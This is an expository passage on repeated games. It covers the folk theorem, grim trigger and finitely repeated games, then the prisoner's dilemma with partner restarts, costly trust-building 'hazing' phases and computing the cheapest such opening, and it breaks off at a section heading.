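# Why the folk theorem does not make cooperation easy: repeated games, restarts and other counterexamples

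## Repeated games and what the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem is a family of results in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose consequences depend on what others choose. It is about repeated games, where the same players face the same situation again and again. If the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behaviour is stable as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Stable means that no player gains by departing from the pattern alone. These patterns include cooperation that would not be stable if the players met only once. The name dates from the 1950s, when game theorists knew the original version but nobody had published it.

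The folk theorem identifies which patterns of behavior can be stable when selfish parties deal with each other repeatedly. It does not determine which of these patterns the players will end up in, so it does not show that they will cooperate if they deal with each other for long enough. It also rests on premises that many real relationships lack. We need a precise statement of the theorem, and a game with numerical payoffs, to see exactly where the inference to cooperation fails.

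### One prisoner's dilemma, played once and played often

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each player then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. An outcome is efficient if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*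 sets out a common view that the puzzle is a conflict between individual and group rationality.

The two players now meet repeatedly. Game theorists call the table above the stage game and each playing of it a round. A history is the record of everything both players have done so far, and a strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action after every possible history. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives the formal definition. After two rounds there are already sixteen possible histories, and a strategy fixes an action after each of them, including those that the strategy itself would never produce. Threats belong to these parts of the plan, which nobody expects to use.

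Players also compare present and future payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 today, the same payoff one round later counts as 2.43, and an endless run of 3s starting now adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Multiplying this total by 1 − δ gives an average per round, here 3, which can be compared directly with payoffs in the stage game.

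δ can also reflect uncertainty about whether the relationship will continue. If the players care about tomorrow as much as today, but the relationship has a fixed chance of ending after each round, δ is the probability that it continues. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or ten at δ = 0.9. If the players are also impatient, δ is the weight they give the next round multiplied by the probability of reaching it. A player who weights the next round at 0.95 and sees a 0.9 chance of reaching it has a δ of 0.855.

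### Grim trigger and the threshold of one half

The simplest strategy that can sustain cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If both players adopt it, each gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Cooperation is worth keeping up if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, and so

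δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the threat no longer deters defection.

An equilibrium of a repeated game should also be subgame perfect, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that players would not want to carry out. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that the equilibrium strategies would never produce. Grim trigger meets this condition. Once someone has defected, both players defect in every later round, and defecting is a best response to a player who always defects.

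The word "someone" in the definition matters because it includes the player's own defections. Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) distinguish this strategy from a variant in which each player watches only the other's record. If Ann defects in round one and both players then follow the variant, Bob defects from round two onwards. Because Bob cooperated in round one, under the variant Ann cooperates in round two and gets 0, when defecting would get her 1. She would do better to defect, so the variant is not subgame perfect, although it leads to the same play as the original strategy on the path both players expect to follow.

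### The payoffs above minmax

The folk theorem depends on each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who replies as well as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because defecting secures at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who always defects allows no more. No equilibrium of the one-shot or repeated game can give a player less than this, because the player could do better by replying as well as possible in each round.

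The players' average payoffs can be plotted on a graph, with one player's on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The four cells of the table are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). By alternating between cells, or by following a coin toss that both can see, the players can reach any point in the kite with these corners. For example, if they repeat three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which the first player defects and the second cooperates, their average payoffs are close to (3.5, 2.25) when δ is near 1. They mostly cooperate, but the second player regularly gives up some payoff to the first. Removing every point where either player gets less than 1 leaves a smaller kite, with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). The efficient payoffs lie on its two outer edges, which meet at (3, 3). The folk theorem covers every point where both players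 get more than 1, including both (3, 3) and (1.1, 1.1), which is barely better than constant defection.

Different average payoffs require different amounts of patience. Suppose the players take turns exploiting each other, so that each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next. The player due to get 0 can defect instead and get 1 in that round and, because mutual defection follows, 1 in every later round. Accepting the 0 and continuing to take turns is worth an average of 5δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 1 when δ ≥ 1/4. Repetition can therefore help even when the players are too impatient to sustain steady cooperation, but it helps less, since turn-taking gives each player an average of only about 2.5 even with δ near 1. Steady mutual cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2. No other strategy can lower that threshold, because no punishment can hold a defector below the 1 per round that grim trigger already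 imposes.

### Two theorems and two kinds of threat

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, generalised the grim-trigger argument. A supergame is an endless sequence of ordinary games, and Friedman's introduction offers oligopoly as the natural case, with a few firms meeting in the same market period after period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate Friedman's theorem. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided the players are patient enough.

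The proof takes only a few steps. The players follow the actions that yield the target. If anyone departs from them, all switch to the stage equilibrium and stay there. That threat is credible because in a stage equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, and this remains true however often the players repeat it. What remains is to compare a gain that comes once with a loss that comes in every later round. If a player gets v per round on the path, d in the round of the best deviation, and y per round in the stage equilibrium, the path holds whenever

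δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − y).

With v = 3, d = 5 and y = 1 this is the threshold of one half again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's theorem covers all of the small kite because the stage equilibrium gives each player exactly the minmax payoff. In many other games the stage equilibrium gives players more than that, so returning to it is a mild punishment. Ray works through an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms in a simplified market each choose a low, medium or high output.

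| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **High** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

In the stage equilibrium, both firms produce medium output and earn 7 each. The minmax payoff is 0, because if one firm produces high output, the other can do no better than produce low output and earn 0. Sustaining (10, 10) by threatening to return to 7 forever requires δ ≥ 5/8. The firms can instead threaten one round in which both produce high output and earn −15 each, followed by a return to (10, 10), with the punishment repeated if either firm deviates from it. This requires only δ ≥ 3/5. Punishing only the firm that deviated lowers the threshold further, to δ ≥ 8/15. That firm produces low output forever and earns 0, while the other produces high output and earns 7. If the punishing firm deviates from this, the two swap roles.

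Fudenberg and Maskin proved that such punishments work in general. For two players, their strategies resemble the single round of mutual flooding. After a deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. Both players may receive low payoffs during this phase, but a player who deviates from it gets at most the minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to the higher payoffs of the original path.

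With three or more players there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone down at once. The group must then punish one member at a time, and the others may find the job costly. So they receive a reward for doing it:

1. All players follow the actions that give the target payoffs.
2. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for T rounds.
3. After that, play moves for good to a path on which each punisher gets a small bonus, compared with what the same player would get after being the target of a punishment.
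4. Whoever departs from the punishment or from the later path becomes the new target, and step 2 begins again.

A player who deviates from the original path gains for one round and is then punished for T rounds, so a large enough T deters deviation. The target of a punishment is already making its best reply, and resisting restarts the T rounds. A punisher who shirks avoids at most T rounds of losses but gives up a bonus in every round after that, and as δ approaches 1 the total value of the bonus exceeds any fixed loss. The construction requires that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward some members without rewarding the target.

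The bonus is needed because players discount the future. For players who do not, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, did without it. In their equilibria, a player who fails to punish is punished in turn, for longer if necessary, and the same applies to whoever must carry out that punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round while the victim gets 0, so each level of punishment must last longer than the one below it. With discounting this fails, because rounds far in the future count too little to deter anyone.

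The theorem guarantees only that some δ below 1 is high enough, and the δ required can be very close to 1. In Ray's version of the proof, punishers do their part if δ^(T+1)/(1 − δ^(T+1)) is at least 2M/γ, where T is the number of rounds of punishment, M is the largest payoff in absolute size, measured from the minmax level, and γ is the bonus. Suppose M is 5, the target lies 1 above minmax for everyone, and the bonus is 0.1. Five rounds of punishment are then enough, and δ must be at least about 0.998 to meet the condition, which means about six hundred expected rounds. This is a loose bound from a proof, and a strategy tailored to the game will often need far less patience.

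### Why nobody may know the last round

If the two players of the prisoner's dilemma know that they will meet exactly ten times, both defect in round ten whatever has happened before, because there is no later round to affect. Play in round nine therefore cannot influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, and it rules out cooperation over a thousand rounds just as it does over ten. If a coin toss after each round instead decides whether the relationship continues, δ is 1/2, which is just high enough for grim trigger to work. Such a relationship can sustain cooperation even though it lasts only two rounds on average, while one of exactly a thousand rounds cannot.

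Backward induction is so powerful here because the stage game has only one equilibrium, so players have nothing to threaten each other with at the end. Benoit and Krishna (1985) showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* that a long finite game can behave much like an endless one if the stage game has several equilibria. In a later survey, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) state the result with the condition that each player has two stage equilibria with different payoffs.

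Adding one action to the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation for most of a finitely repeated game. The third action, walking away, gives both players 0 whenever either chooses it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, with 1 each, but both walking away is now an equilibrium too, since a player whose partner has left gets 0 in any case. Over ten rounds without discounting, the players can agree to cooperate for seven rounds and then defect for three, with the threat that any earlier defection leads both to walk away for the rest of the game. Defecting in round seven gains a player 2 at once but loses 1 in each of the last three rounds, so it leaves the player worse off, and defecting sooner loses more. If both follow the agreement, neither ever walks away, and each collects 7 × 3 + 3 = 24, compared with 10 from defecting throughout.

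In a game of a hundred rounds, the closing phase would still take only three, and the average payoff would be close to 3. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, identifies this as the core of Benoit and Krishna's proof: the final phase has a fixed length, so its effect on the average fades as the game grows. Smith also found the exact condition for the theorem to hold. At least one player must have two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, and the players must be able to use that difference to change a second player's behaviour near the end, then a third's, and so on until they have reached everyone. In Smith's three-player example, the second player's payoff can differ between equilibria only in games of at least five rounds, and the last player's only in games of at least nineteen. Any player this process does not reach,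 including both players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, gets their one stage-equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game.

A little doubt about the other player can also stop the unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who think there is a small chance that their opponent stubbornly follows something like grim trigger. If that chance is one in a hundred, then by their calculation, applied to the payoffs above, it is an equilibrium for selfish players to cooperate as long as at least 250 rounds remain. The possible loss from one bad round is small compared with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a long run of 3s. In a game of a thousand rounds, the players would cooperate for about the first 750.

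An infinite horizon is not enough to sustain cooperation, because players must also have enough future payoff to lose in every round. Benoît and Krishna describe an endless prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and being exploited pays −3, while the discount factor δ starts near 1 and falls slowly towards 1/2. If defecting against a cooperator pays 4, the grim-trigger threshold is 2/4, δ never falls below it, and the folk theorem holds when the decline is slow enough. If it pays 5, the threshold is 3/5. Eventually δ falls below that and cooperation fails from that round on. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round, as it would from a fixed last round. Players can therefore be stuck with permanent defection, however slowly δ declines.

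### Existence, cost, computation and arrival

All of these theorems concern whether an efficient equilibrium exists, which is not enough to determine whether two parties will in fact do well together.

One is how much payoff the players give up to sustain the equilibrium. Under grim trigger they give up nothing, because they get 3 from the first round and never carry out the threat, but not every game works out this well. If the only stable arrangements begin with a stretch of poor rounds, or if punishments sometimes start by accident, the players may sustain cooperation and still fall well short of 3.

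The strategies can also be hard to work out. In the prisoner's dilemma this takes a line of algebra, but in a larger game the players must find the minmax punishment for each player and paths that reward the punishers afterwards. Abreu showed that one worst punishment path per player is enough to support every outcome that any equilibrium can support. This greatly simplifies the problem in theory, but Ray warns that these paths can be hard to compute in applications.

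The folk theorem also doesn't show that players will end up cooperating. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every δ, and patient players can also sustain any other payoffs inside the small kite. If one player plays grim trigger and the other always defects, the cooperator loses the first round and both get 1 in every round after that. Ray writes that the theory of repeated games ends up "explaining too much", and gives the example of firms that sell the same good at the same cost, where the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. With n firms, the threat of a price war sustains a common price if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. The condition is the same for every price between cost and the monopoly price, so it gives no reason to expect the most profitable one. Sufficiently patient firms can even get stuck at a price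 above the monopoly level, which hurts both them and their customers.

The proofs also assume that players face the same partners in the next round and see what the others did. A defector who can replace a partner with a stranger who doesn't know the past need not fear that partner's retaliation. If players see only results that depend partly on chance, a run of bad luck looks like a betrayal. Fudenberg and Maskin point to earlier work in which equilibrium payoffs then fail to approach the efficient ones even as δ goes to 1.

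The players must also carry out their threats. Subgame perfection guarantees only that no player gains by backing out alone. After a defection under grim trigger, both players get 1 in every later round when they could get 3 by cooperating, so both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain, because a punishment doesn't deter players who expect to negotiate their way out of it.

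## When a cheated partner can be replaced: the prisoner's dilemma with restarts

Grim trigger deters defection because the cheated partner is still there in the next round. Suppose instead that either player can end the partnership after any round and immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about the past. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) gives the examples of workers who shirk, quit and find another employer, and borrowers who default, move to another city and find another lender. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) adds trading bots, which may conceal their identity more easily than people do.

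In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a grim-trigger partner gets 5. The partner would defect forever after that, but the defector leaves for a new partner, who also plays grim trigger and so begins by cooperating. The defector gets 5 again. At δ = 0.9, defecting against a new partner every round is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while staying with one partner and cooperating is worth 30. More patience does not make cooperation the better choice, because the defector gets 5 in every round and the cooperator gets 3.

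The problem extends beyond grim trigger. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that no equilibrium has everyone cooperating in the first round of every partnership. Suppose everyone did, whatever they planned to do afterwards. The highest payoff in the game is 5, and each player would get only 3 in the first round of a partnership, so each would average less than 5. A player who defected in the first round and left would get 5, and could repeat this with a new partner in every round. Everyone would therefore want to switch to defecting and leaving. The argument holds at every δ and for every threat, however severe, because the defector leaves before it can be carried out.

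The proof assumes that new partners are available at once, that they have no record of what a player did before, and that the population is so large that one defector does not noticeably change it. If defectors had to wait for a new partner, or if new partners knew their history, cooperation from the first round could be stable again.

### A slow start that makes leaving costly

The remedy is to make the beginning of every partnership unattractive. All players follow the same planned sequence of actions, such as defecting for two rounds and cooperating from then on. If either partner departs from the sequence, the partnership ends and both start again from round one with someone else. Berker and Conitzer call the low-payoff opening rounds a hazing period, and economists usually call them a trust-building phase. Players accept these rounds because cooperation follows, and they don't defect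 later because they would have to go through the opening rounds again.

How much hazing is enough? Call the payoff that the partners eventually repeat forever the goal payoff, which is 3 here. The hazing cost of a round is the goal payoff minus what the partners get in that round, so each round of mutual defection costs each of them 2. Now take a very patient player who follows the plan for a few rounds, deviates, restarts, and does the same to every later partner. In each cycle this player goes through the opening rounds and then collects one deviation payoff. A loyal player who has reached the cooperative phase gets the goal payoff in each of those rounds. The serial deviator therefore loses the hazing cost of the opening rounds and gains the difference between the deviation payoff and the goal payoff. Berker and Conitzer prove that, for δ close enough to 1, the plan is stable exactly when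 the following holds in every round:

hazing cost already paid > deviation payoff − goal payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the right-hand side is 5 − 3 = 2 in any round in which the partners cooperate. One round of hazing lowers a cheater's payoff by 2, which is not quite enough to deter cheating. A player who cheats every second round gets 1, 5, 1, 5, an average of 3, the same as from cooperating. For any δ below 1, the cheater does better than a cooperator because the 5 arrives before the next 1. Two rounds of hazing lower the payoff by 4, which is more than the gain of 2. A player who cheats after every hazing gets 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, an average of only 2.33.

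A player gains nothing by deviating during the hazing itself, because if they cooperate while the partner defects, they get 0 instead of 1 and have to start again.

In this game, the temptation payoff T is 5, the mutual cooperation payoff R is 3 and the mutual defection payoff P is 1. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) shows that patient partners must open with more than (T − R)/(R − P) rounds of defection. That ratio is 1 here, so they need two rounds. If T were 10, the ratio would be 3.5 and they would need four. If T were 4.9, the ratio would be 0.95, and one round would be enough for players with δ of at least 0.95.

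For players who are less patient, the comparison has to include discounting. A cooperating player who defects gains 2 now. In each of the next two rounds, the player gets 1 from a new partner instead of 3 from the old one, and after that both paths give 3. Defection does not pay if

2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2,

which simplifies to δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. Partners who cannot replace each other need only δ ≥ 1/2.

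Longer hazing lowers the threshold for δ. With three rounds the condition is δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.544. As the number of rounds grows, the sum on the left approaches δ/(1 − δ), and the threshold falls towards 1/2, or (T − R)/(T − P) in general. This is the grim-trigger threshold, because a restart followed by endless hazing is as bad as permanent defection. But longer hazing also postpones cooperation for everyone. At δ = 0.51 the partners must defect for five rounds, and their discounted average payoff is 1.07 per round. At δ = 0.6, players who can leave need three rounds of hazing and average 1.43, while grim trigger would give a pair who could not leave 3 per round.

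### A stepping stone between defection and cooperation

With only two actions, hazing has to mean mutual defection. In a larger game the partners can move towards full cooperation in steps. Berker and Conitzer use this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | D | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **C1** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **C2** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

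D is the best reply to every action, so mutual D is the only equilibrium of the stage game. The highest payoff both players can get together is 8 each, when both play C2. Mutual C1 is a more modest form of cooperation that gives 5 each.

Suppose the partners plan to play D, then C1, then C2 forever, which gives them 4, 5, 8, 8 and so on. The hazing costs are 4 in round one and 3 in round two. This plan passes at every step. In round one, nobody can gain by deviating from D. In round two, a deviator gets 11, and the gain of 3 over the goal payoff is less than the hazing cost of 4 from round one. From round three on, a deviator gets 14, and the gain of 6 is less than the total hazing cost of 7.

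Both ways of shortening this sequence fail. If the partners go straight from D to C2, a player who defects in round two has given up only 4 to gain 6. Repeating this with new partners yields 4 and 14 in alternate rounds, an average of 9, which is more than the 8 from loyalty. If the partners skip D and begin with C1, a player can defect immediately with each new partner and get 11 in every round without first giving anything up.

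The partners could also play D twice before moving to C2. This plan is stable, and they give up 8 in hazing, one more than in the plan with C1. But it works for less patient players. The plan with C1 needs 4δ + 3δ² ≥ 6, so δ must be at least about 0.897, while two rounds of D work from about 0.823. Players with δ between those values therefore need the heavier hazing, and more patient players do best with the lighter one. Adding more rounds of C1 would also keep the plan stable, but it would only delay the payoffs of 8.

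Berker and Conitzer prove that in symmetric games where both partners always choose the same action, the best stable plan is a finite hazing period of low payoffs followed by the goal payoff in every round. Suppose a stable plan reaches its goal payoff, the highest in the plan, and later drops below it. Repeating that payoff forever from then on makes the partnership more valuable and keeps the plan stable. In games with many actions, finding the stable hazing period that sacrifices the least payoff is a separate computational problem.

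### Leaving as the harshest punishment

A cheated player can do no more harm by staying to retaliate than by leaving, because the deviator can leave too. If starting again with a new partner is worth V, a deviator whose punishment would leave them with less than V will leave and get V elsewhere. So no punishment can push a player below V, and ending the partnership immediately leaves the player with exactly V. Berker and Conitzer conclude that nothing is lost by considering only plans in which players respond to a deviation by leaving. The threat to leave is also credible. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, a partnership continues only if both players want it to, so a player who expects the other to leave gains nothing by trying to stay.

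V now limits how severely a defector can be punished, as the minmax payoff does in the folk theorem. In the ordinary repeated game, the players can hold a defector to 1 per round. With restarts and two rounds of hazing, a defector at δ = 0.9 still gets an average of 2.62 by starting again. V is the value of the equilibrium from round one, so it depends on what everyone else is doing. A plan that is better for the players who follow it therefore makes restarting less of a punishment, and a plan that gave everyone 3 from the first round would leave no punishment at all.

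The same strategies remain an equilibrium if the players cannot leave. Berker and Conitzer point out that after any deviation, the two partners can behave as if they had just met and return to the first step of the sequence. In the prisoner's dilemma they would defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. A deviator faces the same payoffs as with a new partner, so the deterrent is equally strong. Equilibria with restarts are thus a subset of the equilibria of the ordinary repeated game, and the freedom to leave rules out some of the best payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

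### What the slow start costs

If only a deviation would end a partnership, hazing is a one-off expense. Two rounds of it cost 2 + 2δ in total. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives the loss per round, so the average payoff is

3 − (1 − δ)(2 + 2δ) = 1 + 2δ².

This is 2.62 at δ = 0.9, 2.96 at 0.99 and 2.996 at 0.999. Players who are patient enough can still get payoffs as close to 3 as one likes.

That changes if partnerships also end by accident, as when people move away, fall ill or lose their jobs. Suppose 10% of partnerships break up by chance after each round, and the players carry on with new partners. A new partner can't tell an unlucky player from a defector, so everyone who returns to round one has to go through the hazing again.

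Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, work out how a large population settles down under these conditions. In every round, 10% of pairs have just formed. Of the pairs that formed one round earlier, 90% are still together, so 9% of all pairs are in their second round. The remaining 81% are in their third round or later. With two rounds of hazing, the average payoff per round is

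0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.62.

The figure matches the one for δ = 0.9 above because both sums use the same weights. The earlier loss came from impatience and disappears as δ approaches 1, but this one remains even for players who value the distant future as much as today. At any moment 19% of them are in a hazing round, and they return to hazing whenever their partnerships break up.

Accidental break-ups also weaken the deterrent, because a loyal player may have to restart anyway. Without them, a very patient defector loses 4 to hazing. With a 10% break-up rate, the old partnership would have survived into the next round with probability 0.9 and into the one after with probability 0.81, so the expected loss from defecting is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42, which is still more than the gain of 2.

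Russell and colleagues derive the point at which accidents make cooperation impossible. Let ε be the probability that a partnership restarts although both players kept to the plan. The stability conditions are then the same as before, with δ(1 − ε) in place of δ. Even with unlimited hazing, δ(1 − ε) must exceed (T − R)/(T − P). Since δ is below 1, this is possible only if

ε < (R − P)/(T − P).

In the running game the limit is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Cooperation can therefore survive when partnerships last little more than two rounds on average, but it then benefits the players very little. The table gives the shortest hazing that is stable for very patient players, and their average payoff.

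| Accidental break-ups per round | Rounds of hazing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2.96 |
| 10% | 2 | 2.62 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.98 |
| 40% | 3 | 1.43 |
| 49% | 5 | 1.07 |

Some of this loss arises only because hazing comes in whole rounds. At a 10% break-up rate, a partnership has an expected ten rounds ahead. Let v be the average payoff per round of a player who starts afresh. Over those ten rounds, a loyal player expects 30, while a defector gets 5 once and then v in each of the other nine. Staying loyal is at least as good as defecting if 30 ≥ 5 + 9v, so v can be at most 25/9, or about 2.78. One round of hazing would give 2.8, slightly too high to deter defection, and two rounds would give 2.62, lower than necessary.

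A signal that both partners can see closes the gap. If a public random draw lets seven pairs in eight skip the second round of hazing, the average rises to just under 2.78, and players still gain nothing by defecting. In 2006 the economist Jan Eeckhout proposed a scheme of this kind, where a visible trait such as skin colour determines which pairs start to cooperate early.

### Loans, gifts and bad partners

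Saikat Datta's *Building Trust* (1996) studies slow starts between lenders and borrowers, where a borrower can take the money and look for another lender. Cooperation begins at a low level and grows over time. A borrower who defaults loses the good terms of a mature relationship and goes back to the poor terms of a new one. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara observe that this is the same sanction as hazing, because the low value of a new partnership deters defection. Datta's players can raise the level of cooperation gradually, as with C1 in the three-action game, whereas players of a prisoner's dilemma must go straight from defection to full cooperation.

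In Rachel Kranton's *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996), partners also build up cooperation over time, and the gradual build-up again works as a sanction. When players differ and cannot tell in advance what kind of partner they have met, starting with low stakes also lets them learn about a partner before they have much to lose.

This second use is central to *Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (1996) by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray. They assume that players don't know each other's type and that no information passes between partnerships. Starting with low stakes separates partners who are willing to cooperate from those who are not. It also reduces players' early payoffs, which is its only use in Datta's setting, where everyone is alike and the early rounds reveal nothing.

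The presence of players who always defect can sustain cooperation without hazing. Rafael Rob and Huanxing Yang consider a population in which some players always defect, some always cooperate, and the rest act in their own interest. A self-interested player who finds a cooperative partner has a reason to stay, because the next partner may be a defector. In the running game, suppose that a share x of the players looking for a partner always defects and that everyone else cooperates from round one. A player who defects and leaves every time averages 5(1 − x) + x = 5 − 4x per round. A patient player who cooperates, and leaves only after meeting a defector, eventually finds a good partner and gets 3 per round from then on. Cooperating is therefore better only if x is more than one half, which means that most of the players looking for a partner must be defectors. This does not contradict the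 impossibility result, since not everyone cooperates in round one.

Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, replace the bad rounds with a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship. In their evolutionary model, this custom can lead to trust and cooperation, and they predict that suitable gifts may have little use value. The hazing condition explains why waste helps, since only the part of a gift's cost that benefits nobody deters defection. If two players exchange gifts that are worth as much to the receiver as they cost the giver, neither loses anything by starting a new relationship. A player could also accept a valuable gift and disappear.

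In the prisoner's dilemma, a useless gift that costs 2.5 lets patient partners cooperate from the first round. A serial defector has to buy one for every new partner and so gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from loyalty. Cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.8, because the discounted cost of the next gift, 2.5δ, must be at least the 2 gained by defecting. The gift also wastes less than two rounds of mutual defection, which lose up to 4, because players can adjust the price of a gift more finely than the number of rounds.

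Having to wait for a new partner can deter cheating, just as hazing does. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the risk of unemployment gives workers a reason not to shirk. In the running game, if a player without a partner gets 0, each round of waiting gives the player 3 less than cooperation would. For very patient players, an expected wait of more than two-thirds of a round then outweighs the gain of 2 from cheating, even without hazing.

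Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara use none of these devices. Their players are identical, have only the two actions of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, exchange no gifts and find new partners at once. Each player has a fixed chance of dying after every round, and if one partner dies, the survivor looks for another. Under these assumptions, they derive how long the trust-building phase must be for a given survival rate. They also find that most of the equilibria with sufficiently long trust-building resist invasion, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different strategy could not do better than the existing population.

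Needlessly long hazing is more fragile if players can talk. Newcomers could use a new word to recognise each other, start cooperating sooner among themselves, and imitate everyone else the rest of the time. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara argue that only the shortest stable hazing period withstands such newcomers, provided the newcomers' own behaviour would still be stable once they arrived.

More surprisingly, they show that not every player needs to begin a new partnership by defecting. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 55 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 60, and the cooperator gets −1. Each player survives a round with probability 0.95. If everyone defects for one round and then cooperates, the average payoff is about 49.6. There is also an equilibrium in which roughly nine in ten of the players looking for a partner cooperate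 from the first round, while the rest defect once before cooperating. Two players of the same kind stay together. When the two kinds meet, the late cooperator gets 60, the early one gets −1, and they separate. Both kinds average about 54.4.

The mixture is stable because a kind that becomes slightly more common then earns less than the other. A few more early cooperators would raise the average payoff of both kinds, but the late cooperators' payoff would rise faster because they would have more players to exploit, so they would become more common again. The risk of a mismatch also deters players from leaving a good partner, since they may next meet one of the other kind. This partly replaces hazing, so most new pairs can skip the bad first round. In the running game, mixing raises the average payoff much less. At a 1% break-up rate, about 99% of those looking for a partner need only one round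 of hazing as long as the rest insist on two, which raises the average from 2.960 to 2.979.

All of these models assume that a new partner learns nothing about the past. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* relaxes this assumption by letting partners who have reached the cooperative phase write each other letters of reference. Nobody can verify what a letter says, so its content is worthless as evidence, but the existence of letters still shortens the trust-building period in new partnerships and makes the equilibrium more efficient.

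## Computing the least costly way to start a partnership

In the prisoner's dilemma, partners who need a slow start only have to decide how many rounds to defect before they cooperate. Games with more actions allow many openings, and partners give up much less payoff in some than in others. Berker and Conitzer formulate finding the opening that gives up the least payoff as an optimisation problem called OptRep.

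Each action that both partners might play has a hazing cost and a threshold. The threshold is the most that a player could get by deviating from the action, minus the goal payoff. By the stability condition for restarts, very patient partners can safely play an action only after their total hazing cost exceeds its threshold. The OptRep problem is to find the opening that has the smallest total cost while meeting this condition for every action, including the goal action. In the three-action game with D, C1 and C2, the goal action C2 has a threshold of 6, and playing D and then C1 brings the total cost to 7, which is enough.

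The total is the right thing to minimise because very patient players get almost the same average payoff from all stable plans with the same goal payoff. Plans with equal totals count as equivalent, and any representative of the class with the lowest total solves the problem, hence the name.

An optimal plan ends by repeating its highest payoff forever. Suppose the partners follow a stable plan until round k, when it first reaches its highest payoff, and then repeat the round-k action forever. A loyal player now gets more from round k onwards than under the original plan. A deviator also gains, because the next partnership follows the improved plan too, but the deviator must first go through the opening again. Discounting therefore makes the improvement worth less to the deviator than to the loyal player, so the plan is still stable in every round up to k. It is also stable in later rounds,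 because the players face the same choice there as in round k. The argument works at any δ. When δ is close enough to 1, the repeated payoff is the highest that two players can get by choosing the same action.

### Payoffs that fall before they rise

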